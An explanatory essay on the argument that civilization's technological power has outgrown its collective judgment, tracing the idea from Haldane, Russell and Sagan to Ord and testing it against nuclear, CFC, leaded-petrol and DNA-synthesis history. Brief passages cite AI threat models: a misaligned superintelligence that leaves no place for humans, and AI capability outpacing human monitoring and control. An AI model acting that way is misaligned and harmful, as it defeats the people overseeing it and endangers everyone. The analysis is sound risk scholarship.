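# The argument that civilization's power outpaces its wisdom

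## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Since at least the 1920s, when the First World War was the recent example, writers have argued that technology gives humanity power faster than humanity learns to use it well. The modern argument treats this mismatch as the root of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the idea its best-known wording in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made it the central idea of *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

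According to this claim, the problem lies mainly in how people make decisions, individually and collectively, and only secondarily in any particular weapon or machine. If that is right, a treaty on one weapon does not address the cause, and the problem will return with the next dangerous invention.

### Sagan in 1994

*Pale Blue Dot* is mostly about the planets and the case for sending people to them. Sagan makes the argument about wisdom late in the book, when he explains why a species might need a second home. He writes that, for the first time in the Earth's history, a species has become able to wipe itself out and to travel to other worlds, both through the same body of technology.

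Sagan compares the dates of inventions with the dates when someone noticed their harm, to show how people stumble into dangers of their own making. Chemists invented CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, in the 1920s and 1930s. In 1974 scientists found that these gases attack the ozone layer, and fifteen years later a worldwide ban on making them was taking effect. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, yet by Sagan's account nobody grasped the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. He infers that other such dangers, perhaps worse ones, still await discovery. Because he chose the cases, they cannot show how often inventions turn out this way, but they do show that people can take decades to discover a technology's dangers.

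The phrase "time of perils" comes from a passage in which Sagan imagines the same story on many worlds. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and these beings discover that they can use the laws of nature to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Almost at once, they have the means to alter their planet. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

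Sagan was responding to J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist who had argued that people should assume they live at no special moment in the life of their species. Gott calculated from the species' age alone that humanity would last more than 12 years and less than 8 million, with 97.5 percent confidence in each bound. Sagan thought the argument had a "strange, vaporish quality". He replied that people also know that the means of self-destruction and the means of leaving Earth are both recent. Given that knowledge, humanity's short-term prospects look worse than Gott's figures suggest, and its long-term prospects look better. Philosophers now discuss this idea as the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short dangerous period.

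The sentence later writers quote most comes from Sagan's answer to a proposal that people give up dangerous technology. He considers a return to simple farming under an authoritarian government, and then a return to hunting and gathering. He argues that the farming society would need an elite to police knowledge, which would lead to abuse and then revolt, and that ordinary envy and competition would keep pushing people back towards invention. Hunting and gathering could feed a few tens of millions at most, and neither society could deflect an asteroid. He grants that many dangers come from science and technology, but says they arise "more fundamentally, because we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He adds that the powers people now hold require more consideration and foresight than anyone has ever had to show.

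A few pages later, Sagan warns that if people continue to accumulate "only power and not wisdom, we will surely destroy ourselves". The warning is conditional, and he also writes that humans have repeatedly made lasting social changes that nearly everyone thought impossible. He expects any descendants who reach other stars to have changed their institutions and themselves. But he calls the outcome "only a matter of natural selection", and on that reading whoever survives must have been wise enough and whoever perishes was not, which makes the warning true by definition. It is informative only if one can judge how wise a civilization is before learning whether it survived.

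### Ord's restatement

Ord quotes Sagan's sentence and argues that humanity's power has grown until it can destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". He says humanity lacks maturity, coordination and foresight. As the gap widens, the risk keeps rising, and he thinks this cannot last. Within a few centuries, he argues, humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term future.

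Toby Ord's history of human power starts with cooperation. A lone human on the savannah was unremarkable, but people could share what they knew with their band and pass it on to their children, so innovations accumulated. Three transitions sped up the accumulation: farming about 10,000 years ago, the scientific method about 400 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. The first atomic explosion, in 1945, began the Precipice, Ord's name for the time of perils. From then on, he holds, the threat humanity poses to itself exceeded the threat from nature.

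That comparison starts from humanity's survival so far. *Homo sapiens* has lasted some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried even a one percent chance of extinction per century, the odds of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord concludes, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), that natural risk must be lower than about one in a thousand per century. His own best guesses in the book are around one in a hundred for the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse in the twentieth century, and around one in six for existential risk in the present one. He presents these as rough and open to revision, and they are considered opinions, because there are no past human extinctions to count. The larger figure explains why he calls the situation unsustainable, since at a steady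 one in six per century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries.

The book opens with a story that illustrates the lack of wisdom. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped warning charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had no radio contact and could not tell whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and the political officer, who held the other half of the firing key, consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Ord admits that Savitsky might have backed down on his own. Still, nobody involved wanted a nuclear war, and the decision depended on which submarine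 Arkhipov had boarded.

Ord's "if at all" is hard to reconcile with the large gains the same chapter records in how people live and treat one another. Before the Industrial Revolution one person in ten could read, and now more than eight in ten can. Reformers won recognition for the rights of women, children, the poor and minorities, and violence became much less morally acceptable. Ord's claim is therefore easier to defend if it means only that humanity as a whole has gained little in its ability to foresee dangers to its own future and to act on them together. This narrower claim is also the one that evidence can test.

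### The longer line of descent

The modern argument took shape in an exchange between the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Haldane gave a lecture called *Daedalus* in 1923, and Russell answered it with *Icarus*. The political scientist Charles Rubin recounts in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* (2005) that Haldane conceded science was handing mankind something like a box of matches given to a baby. Haldane was still hopeful, because he thought applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people can no longer bear them. He also thought modern war had become so destructive that it might force nations into a world government, which preaching had failed to achieve. He welcomed any development that left moral progress as the only alternative to destruction.

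In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) argued that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, so it does good when those purposes are good and harm when they are evil. He judged the purposes of his own day mainly evil. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. People likewise carry instincts for power and rivalry from an older environment, he argued, and industry has removed what once held those instincts in check. He wrote, "Over-eating is not a serious danger, but over-fighting is." In his view, science had not given men more self-control or kindliness, and industry had organised them by nation, with nothing comparable at the level of the world.

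*Icarus* also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to close the gap. If physiologists found an injection that made rulers benevolent, they would have to take it themselves before they wanted to use it that way. Otherwise they would sell their skills to armies. "Only kindliness can save the world", Russell writes, and people who lacked it would not produce it even if they knew how. The remaining hope he saw was a world government set up by force, perhaps by the United States, which might become less harsh over time. He was not sure that this would be better than collapse.

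Others took up the theme between the wars and after Hiroshima. Raymond Fosdick, an American lawyer who later led the Rockefeller Foundation, made the contrast in the title of *The Old Savage in the New Civilization* (1928). Winston Churchill, in his essay "Fifty Years Hence" (1931), feared that science would destroy what makes life worth living unless mercy, pity, peace and love grew equally. General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, spoke in 1948 of a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". Russell returned to the subject in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), describing a race "between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends" (quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes 366*). He argues that ignorance and incompetence have kept the species alive so far, so when people's aims are foolish, every gain in competence does harm.

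By the twenty-first century, heads of state and of companies were saying similar things. Ord quotes Barack Obama's 2016 speech at Hiroshima: "Technological progress without an equivalent progress in human institutions can doom us." In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "The Adolescence of Technology". It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei applies the question to powerful AI and doubts whether existing social and political systems are mature enough to handle it. Unlike the earlier writers, he is building the technology he warns about, although Haldane, a working scientist, came close.

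These people broadly agree that power has outpaced wisdom, but they differ on what is missing. For Churchill and Bradley it is a moral quality, compassion or conscience. Russell in 1924 wants kindliness and self-control, but also an organisation larger than the nation. Sagan stresses foresight and restraint. Obama asks for better institutions and, in the same speech, for a "moral revolution". Ord emphasises coordination and foresight, while Amodei worries about the maturity of whole systems. These differences affect which remedies would work. Better forecasts only help people with bad purposes pursue them more effectively, and if institutions are the trouble, good people in rival states may still race each other towards a result that none of them wants.

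Rubin also finds the demand for moral progress ambiguous. It can mean that people should come closer to ideals they already hold, as Abraham Lincoln thought of the equality proclaimed in the Declaration of Independence. Or it can mean, as Haldane thought, that new powers call for new ideals. Rubin objects that if morality merely adjusts to what technology makes possible, nobody has a standard for calling the adjustment an improvement. The objection bears on any claim that wisdom lags, because whoever makes the claim needs to explain what humanity has fallen behind.

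### Power, wisdom and the gap

Existential risk is the newest of the terms. Ord's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020) traces the worry about human survival from a lecture H. G. Wells gave around 1900 through the atomic scientists, Russell, and Albert Einstein after 1945. In the early 1980s the journalist Jonathan Schell pointed out that losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone, because it also destroys the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the point in 1984 by comparing three cases: peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was larger than the difference between the first two, though most people think the opposite.

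In 2002 Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher at Oxford, widened the idea beyond extinction to include other permanent losses, such as an irreversible collapse of civilization or an unending tyranny. Even the Black Death, which may have killed a tenth of the world's people, posed no existential risk by this definition, because civilization carried on.

In this argument, "power" means what people can do to the world with their technology, for good or harm, so it includes vaccines as well as warheads. Ord insists that humanity needs technology to reach its potential and to survive natural disasters. He thinks the problem is more a lack of wisdom than an excess of technology.

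Wisdom is harder to define. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord says he means the ability to make wise decisions for humanity's future, which is circular on its own. He makes this more concrete through what he calls civilizational virtues. He treats humanity as a group agent, as people do with a country when they say a policy is in America's interest, and asks whether it behaves prudently and patiently. He says humanity is "crazily impatient and imprudent".

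Ord illustrates the claim by comparing humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years. Scaled to an 80-year human life, humanity, at 200,000 years, is sixteen, which is old enough to get into serious trouble. Ord equates a four-year election cycle with four hours of that life (the calculation gives closer to three), so even people who look three elections ahead are planning for only half a day. Someone who staked the rest of their life on what seemed attractive that afternoon would seem reckless. The analogy is limited because a teenager matures on a biological schedule and usually has adults nearby, and a species has neither advantage. It illustrates imprudence at the scale of a species but gives no reason to expect humanity to grow out of it.

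Russell gives a fuller account of wisdom in his 1954 essay *Knowledge and Wisdom*. He begins with a sense of proportion, the capacity to take in all the important factors in a problem and give each its due weight. Specialisation makes this harder. A physicist who studies the atom from pure curiosity may put the means of destroying the human race into the hands of "powerful lunatics", and a physicist's training does not require considering this. But a person can take a wide view and still want the wrong things. Russell's example is Hegel, whose philosophy of history covered all the ages and taught that Germany had led the world's progress since about the year 400. So wisdom also needs "a certain awareness of the ends of human life". Russell says its essence is emancipation from "the tyranny of the here and now", a gradual approach to impartiality between what is near and what is remote. He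 thinks education can teach wisdom to some degree, a much more hopeful view than in his injection story thirty years earlier.

Ord's virtues and Russell's account both include patience and a long view. Russell adds the choice of aims, without which a definition of wisdom would let a far-sighted tyranny count as wise. In this report, wisdom therefore means humanity's ability to make good decisions about its own future, including the choice of aims. Collective judgment means the part of that ability that shows in what groups, institutions and states decide together. It is the easiest part to observe, because treaties, laws and failures to agree leave records, whereas the wisdom of a whole species does not.

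In the same essay, Russell writes that every increase in knowledge and skill makes wisdom more necessary, because it enlarges people's capacity to do harm if their purposes are unwise. The gap is thus the difference between the judgment that a given level of power requires and the judgment people have. It can widen even while judgment improves, if growing power raises the requirement faster. Supporters and critics of the claim therefore have to compare how much judgment has improved with how much the need for it has grown, since a list of humanity's blunders or moral achievements cannot settle the question.

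### Four premises

Put in a form that evidence can reach, the argument has four premises.

1. Technological power grows fast.
2. Collective judgment grows slowly by comparison.
3. When power outgrows judgment, existential risk rises.
4. People can raise judgment by deliberate effort.

The first two claims are about how fast power and wisdom grow, which is hard to compare because nobody has a common unit for explosive yield and statesmanship. Haldane would have accepted that judgment lags for a time but denied that the lag would last, because he thought people learn from danger. Those who expect a lasting lag need to explain its cause, and the sociologist William Ogburn and the philosopher Hans Jonas each proposed one. The next claim is that the gap creates existential risk, but a person could accept that people are powerful and foolish while doubting that the combination threatens the whole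 species. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, complains that its advocates have not explained this step in enough detail.

The practical conclusion depends on the premise that judgment can be improved. Without it, the other three premises would support only despair or an attempt to halt technology. Ord argues in the interview that the obstacle is disunity more than a lack of intelligence. If humanity were a single player, he says, it could develop its powers carefully and would probably be safe. But when one country holds back, another may go ahead and create the same danger. Institutions that let countries bind themselves jointly would therefore count as an increase in wisdom even if no individual became wiser. This answers part of Russell's puzzle about kindliness, since self-interested states sometimes do sign agreements that restrain them all, but it does not address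 the part about aims.

The current debate over AI gives some indication of how widely people hold the premises about speed. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first circulated in December 2025 and since revised, analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about the risks and effects of AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, and had human reviewers check samples. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then grouped the chains of reasoning on each side by mechanism. Among the pessimistic chains, 14 relied on a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, and 11 on technology outpacing human oversight.

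The idea that power outruns control is one of the leading pessimistic arguments among the guests of one programme, though it supports only about a tenth of their pessimistic conclusions. The host chose the guests, and the figures count arguments, so a guest who makes many can have more weight than one who makes few. Oversight is also narrower than judgment, so a guest might believe that people are foolish about their aims without mentioning oversight.

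Koçak and colleagues paired opposing arguments about existential risk and looked for the underlying disagreements. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 percent of these disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, and values 11 percent. Their worked example contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree mainly about whether safety measures can keep pace. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, and he points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and modify themselves, and he argues that an existential failure leaves no second chance to respond.

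## Has technological power grown faster than collective judgment?

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about pace, but power and judgment share no unit, so nobody can test which grows faster without first defining "faster." Researchers could compare an index of power with an index of judgment, estimate how far judgment falls short of what a given level of power requires, or count the years between the recognition of a technology's danger and the first binding control on it (the control lag).

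### What "faster" could mean

The best-known index of power uses energy. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much they use, and *Physical AI* (2026) gives the usual continuous version of his scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is the power, in watts, that a civilization uses continuously. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, so K is about 0.73. World energy use has roughly quadrupled since the mid-1960s, but K has risen by only about 0.06 because the scale is logarithmic. A writer can therefore make the same growth look fast or slow by choosing which figure to report.

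Energy is also a poor guide to danger. *Physical AI* cautions that the index measures how much energy a civilization directs, not what that energy makes possible. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) adds a second dimension, the energy used per operation. It traces humanity from the first writing to 2025 in four plots, which cover processing information, storing it, sending it and building things. This gives a fuller picture of what people can do, but a laboratory needs hardly any energy to make a lethal virus, so humanity could gain that ability without any visible change in K.

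An index of judgment has the same problem. If literacy were the index, Ord's figures would put the rise since before the Industrial Revolution at eightfold, or seventy percentage points. Neither number can be compared with a change of 0.06 in K to show whether power or judgment has grown faster.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, work through this problem for AI. They write the gap between capability and control as a subtraction:

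G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Capability here means what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. Control means the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. If both could be measured on a common scale, the gap between them would widen whenever capability grew faster than control. This is true by definition and is not evidence that capability is growing faster.

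Sienicki and Sienicki stress that power and judgment have no common scale, and that rescaling two unrelated indices to run from 0 to 1 does not create one. In an invented example, a power index rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while a judgment index rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Power starts 0.2 behind and ends 0.2 ahead, so it has overtaken judgment. If the same power data are put on a logarithmic scale, the power index might instead rise from 0.7 to 0.8. Power then starts 0.3 ahead and ends 0.2 ahead, so the gap has narrowed.

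The formula therefore yields no safety threshold or probability of catastrophe, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. A widening gap may still be within a comfortable margin, and a constant gap may never have been safe. They allow for a hypothetical boundary beyond which controls are inadequate, but they don't assign it a value, and crossing it would not show that disaster follows. They advise assessors to keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, since a good average can hide a missing safeguard. These cautions apply at least as strongly to humanity's power and wisdom, because those terms are vaguer than "AI capability" and "control".

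The shortfall is closest to what Sagan and Ord mean. It is R(P) − J, where R(P) is the judgment that a level of power P requires and J is the judgment people have. Both terms have the same unit, at least in principle. Nobody knows the function R, but people can list what it demands in particular cases. For example, two states with nuclear missiles on alert need leaders who know what their own forces are doing, have a fair idea of what the other side has, and can talk to each other quickly. A historian can check whether the leaders met these requirements.

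Gains in power also do not always require more wisdom, because some technologies make good decisions easier. Reconnaissance satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's missile silos without sending inspectors, and the arms treaties of the 1970s relied on them. A simple comparison of how fast power and wisdom grow leaves out this effect.

Historians can date both ends of a control lag, but the measure does not account for how much technical change each year contains. Sienicki and Sienicki instead compare the time between consequential changes to a system with the time people need to assess a change and respond. If changes come faster than responses, safeguards tend to run late, although old restrictions may cover the new case and developers can delay deployment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which a century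 of intellectual progress takes place in the decade from 1925 to 1935. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first nuclear test ban. At ten times the speed, diplomats would have had less than two years to do the same.

### Two measures of power

Explosive yield has grown most abruptly. The heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War, the British Grand Slam, had the force of about 6.5 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb about 15,000 tons. In November 1952 the United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device, Ivy Mike, at 10.4 million tons, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 million tons. Between 1945 and 1961, the yield of the most powerful weapon grew more than seven-million-fold. Ord writes that only six years after Hiroshima, a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives of the Second World War. The interval was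 closer to seven years, but the energy comparison holds, since the usual estimates for the whole war come to a few million tons.

No state has tested a bomb larger than the one the Soviet Union detonated in 1961. Most warheads in today's arsenals yield the equivalent of tens or hundreds of thousands of tons of TNT, because accurate missiles made enormous bombs unnecessary. Measured by explosive yield, power jumped and then levelled off, which gave collective judgment sixty-five years to catch up. The premise that power grows fast is true of that jump, but it is true of technology in general only if further jumps keep happening in other fields.

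DNA synthesis is the usual candidate for a technology that has outpaced collective judgment. Synthesis companies make genes to order from sequences that customers send, and the biotechnology analyst Robert Carlson (2022) has collected their prices since 2000, largely by calling people. In his table, gene synthesis cost $25 per base in 1999, $4 in 2003, $1 in 2006 and 2 cents in 2017. The price of a thousand-base gene thus fell from $25,000 to $20 in eighteen years, halving about every 21 months. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports a similar fall, more than a thousandfold since 2002, when researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA.

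Carlson himself warns against treating the curve as a law of nature. Companies have often sold DNA below cost, to win other business or on the way to bankruptcy, so prices can rise again. He also finds the comparison with computing misleading, because buyers need only one copy of a finished sequence, whereas every new chip needs more transistors. An update on his website, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), adds that no company has released new performance figures for synthesis machines since 2008. The best machines are private, so outsiders can no longer see how productive they are.

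Price may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists among the field's "myths" the idea that cheap mail-order DNA will make it easier for terrorists to create biological weapons. It gives a price of about 30 cents per base pair, twice Carlson's figure for that year, which suggests how rough these numbers are. Turning purchased DNA into something dangerous takes skills that a falling price does not supply. But according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the number of people who could build a virus from synthetic DNA has grown from dozens in 2002 to many thousands. If that estimate is right, dangerous ability has grown, though by less than the price curve implies.

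### How long control takes

The table gives control lags for five technologies. It separates national rules from international ones, because the two can lie decades apart.

| Technology | Danger recognised | Early national control | International or worldwide control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | West German limits, 1971 (46 years) | Last national ban, Algeria, 2021 (96 years) |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | None on a state's own arsenal | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (18 years); Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (23 years) |
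| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | US rules for publicly funded laboratories, 1976 (3 years) | None comparable |
| CFCs | 1974 | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 (4 years) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 (13 years) |
| DNA made to order | About 2007 | None by 2024 (17 years and running) | None |

Leaded petrol has the longest lag, and ignorance does not explain it. In October 1924 workers at a refinery in New Jersey went mad and died after handling the lead additive. New York City banned the fuel, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925, where health experts warned about lead in city air. But a government committee found no grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed. National limits came only in the early 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The lag ranges from weeks to 96 years, depending on whether one looks at New York, Bonn or the whole world.

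The date of the first control on nuclear weapons makes the political response look faster than it was. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which addressed fallout but did not limit the weapons themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, committed most states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The SALT I agreements of 1972 set the first limits on American and Soviet arsenals, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing for another fourteen years.

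The Montreal Protocol also began modestly. It required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. It is still the optimists' best case, since nearly every state joined and the ozone layer is recovering. Its 13-year control lag is counted from the warning that Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published in 1974, so it leaves out the decades between the invention of CFCs and that warning. Control lag begins at recognition because no institution can control a danger that nobody has noticed. Sagan's examples were chiefly about a separate question, whether societies should have looked harder.

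Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, is the hardest case for the definition of the lag. In 1973 some of the biologists developing it warned of its risks, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the risk, and that researchers should not yet attempt some experiments. These recommendations were not legally binding, but scientists largely followed them. The lag ended in 1975 if voluntary restraint counts. On a strict reading it ended in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the laboratories it funded.

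The dangers later proved much smaller than the biologists had feared, and the Institutes relaxed the rules. Asilomar was quick, but a short control lag does not prove good judgment, since a society could restrict every invention within a year and still judge poorly.

Regulation of made-to-order DNA is still unfinished. According to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a US biosecurity advisory board warned in the mid-2000s that synthesis could yield agents as harmful as the worst known pathogens, and recommended that companies screen their orders. Seventeen years later, no country required screening. The research organisation RAND reports that screening is not a legal requirement across the European Economic Area, where some companies check orders and customers voluntarily and others do little. In 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity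 Modernization and Innovation Act*, which would require the Secretary of Commerce to write rules on the security of synthesis.

The completed lags seem to shrink down the table, from 96 years to 18 to 13, but much of this is an artefact of leaving out cases that have not finished yet. A technology whose danger people recognised in 1925 could have a completed lag of up to a century, while one recognised in 2010 can appear in the list today only if control took sixteen years or less. Lags in any such list will therefore tend to shrink over time, even if societies are not learning. Adding unfinished cases such as DNA synthesis removes some of the bias, but then someone has to decide which worrying technologies without controls belong on the list.

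A different selection could reverse the trend. In 1899, at The Hague, several European powers agreed not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. The German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, and in 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war. The lag from the first large attack to control is ten years if measured to the Protocol, which is shorter than for nuclear weapons, and negative if measured to the 1899 agreement, which failed to prevent the attack. A list that started with gas and ended with DNA synthesis would show lags getting longer. But in 1995, states banned laser weapons designed to blind before any army had used them in battle.

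Scientists have recently tried to act even earlier, before the technology exists. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (Lean, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of scientists called in 2024 for a prohibition on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. It adds that early discussion of mirror life was enthusiastic and overlooked the danger. So far the prohibition is only a recommendation, like Asilomar, and the control lag has not ended, but no control in the table came before the technology it dealt with.

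The lags are long in most of the cases, and the evidence that they are getting shorter is weak. This supports the premise that judgment is slow, but five cases are too few to show that it is getting slower relative to power.

### The optimists' evidence

Optimists point first to the decline in nuclear warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate, puts the global total at about 70,300 at its peak in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent. They argue that judgment does not always lag behind power, since governments dismantled weapons they had already paid for. They also note that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even during the Cold War.

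The fall in warhead numbers is less reassuring than it first appears. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of the cuts came in the 1990s, and that today's forces are far more capable than those of the 1950s, so equal totals would not mean equal power. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) also warns that warheads vary greatly in destructive power, and that governments keep the exact numbers secret. The total also includes retired warheads that await dismantling. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total fell by 144 over the latest year, while the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745. According to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, new warheads will probably soon outnumber those that the United States and Russia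 dismantle each year, and the total would then start to rise.

Ord grants that literacy and moral concern have increased. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that violence has declined over centuries. Homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War. Pinker attributes part of the decline to reason, trade and government, so his book is also an argument that judgment has grown a good deal.

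Statisticians have disputed the claim that the relative peace since 1945 shows a decline in war. War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous wars account for most of the dead. In 2018 Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, analysed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He estimated that a war that kills ten times as many people is only about three or four times as rare. If war sizes follow this pattern and wars start at random about once every two years, a quiet stretch like the one since 1945 is not surprising. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb had reached a similar view using two thousand years of data.

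Other statisticians disagree. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest, and allowed the distribution of battle deaths to change at an unknown date. They found that it probably did change for the better, most likely around 1950. The two sides differ mostly because they give weight to different wars. The largest wars matter most for existential risk, but they also have the least data, so Pinker's evidence is weakest on the wars most relevant to the argument about power and wisdom. His evidence on homicide is much better, but we can infer little from a lower murder rate about how well states handle a weapon that could kill billions.

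### October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the strongest single piece of evidence against the comforting view that nuclear weapons have gone unused because of good judgment. Besides the B-59 submarine incident, Ord describes how a Soviet general in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 27 October, against Khrushchev's explicit orders. Kennedy had agreed beforehand that the United States would attack Cuba at once if this happened, but he changed his mind and sent a secret ultimatum giving the Soviets twenty-four hours to commit to removing the missiles. Khrushchev also knew that Cuban gunners were eager to shoot down another plane and that he could not stop them, so he hurried out a statement that ended the crisis before the morning's reconnaissance flights.

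American leaders assumed that a non-nuclear attack on Cuba would meet a non-nuclear response. They did not know that the Soviets had 158 nuclear warheads on the island, more than 90 of them tactical weapons for destroying an invasion fleet. Khrushchev had at first let the local commander decide whether to fire these. He then ordered that nobody use them without his permission, but feared that his officers would disobey. Castro urged him to use nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded, though he expected Cuba to be annihilated.

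Shortly after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy put the chance that it would have ended in nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even". Paul Nitze, who advised Kennedy's war council, estimated 10 percent the day after it ended and thought his colleagues would put it higher. Ord considers both estimates somewhat too pessimistic given what the two men knew, but neither knew about the Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Taking those into account, Ord estimates between 10 and 50 percent. These are opinions about a single event, and there is no way to check them. Ord also stresses that a nuclear war might not have ended humanity or civilization, so the chance of an existential catastrophe was lower.

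Leaders with nuclear arsenals need to control their own forces, know roughly what the other side has and communicate quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev did not fully control his forces, Kennedy was wrong about the weapons in Cuba, and Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important messages. Both leaders wanted to avoid war and worked hard to do so, but judgment still fell short of what the weapons required in all three respects. This supports Ord's view that good intentions at the top are not enough.

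The Cuban missile crisis also shows judgment recovering quickly. Within ten months the two governments had set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and signed the test ban, after eighteen years without a treaty. This fits Haldane's expectation that danger would teach people, but relying on that mechanism means relying on frights that stop short of catastrophe.

### Wisdom or luck?

The absence of nuclear war since 1945, even during the 1962 crisis, is only weak evidence that the world is run wisely, because a badly run world could have avoided war by luck. If careful institutions keep the chance of nuclear war at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty-one years is about 92 percent. If the institutions are poor and the yearly chance is 1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for that long is still about 44 percent. The peaceful record is only about twice as likely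 with careful institutions as with poor ones, so it should about double a person's odds that the world is well run, and someone who started out fairly sure that it was badly run would still think so.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war had been above about 3.6 percent, the chance of getting through eighty-one years without one would have been under one in twenty. This makes it hard to sustain claims that the world has constantly been on the edge of nuclear war. But the record does not rule out a risk of 1 percent a year, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within seventy years.

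People would remember a nuclear war that left survivors, so the absence of one is ordinary evidence about the risk. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was. Nick Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers dispute how much it should weaken survival as evidence, but few would treat humanity's existence as proof of its prudence.

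Better evidence comes from how each close call ended. In November 1979 someone at the US air defence command fed a training tape into the live warning system, and screens displayed a massive Soviet attack. Following procedure, officers compared the display with raw data from satellites and radars, and within minutes they knew it was false. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles and reported a malfunction, largely because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right, but another officer on duty might have reported an attack. On the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962, the decision whether to fire a nuclear torpedo depended on where one man happened to be.

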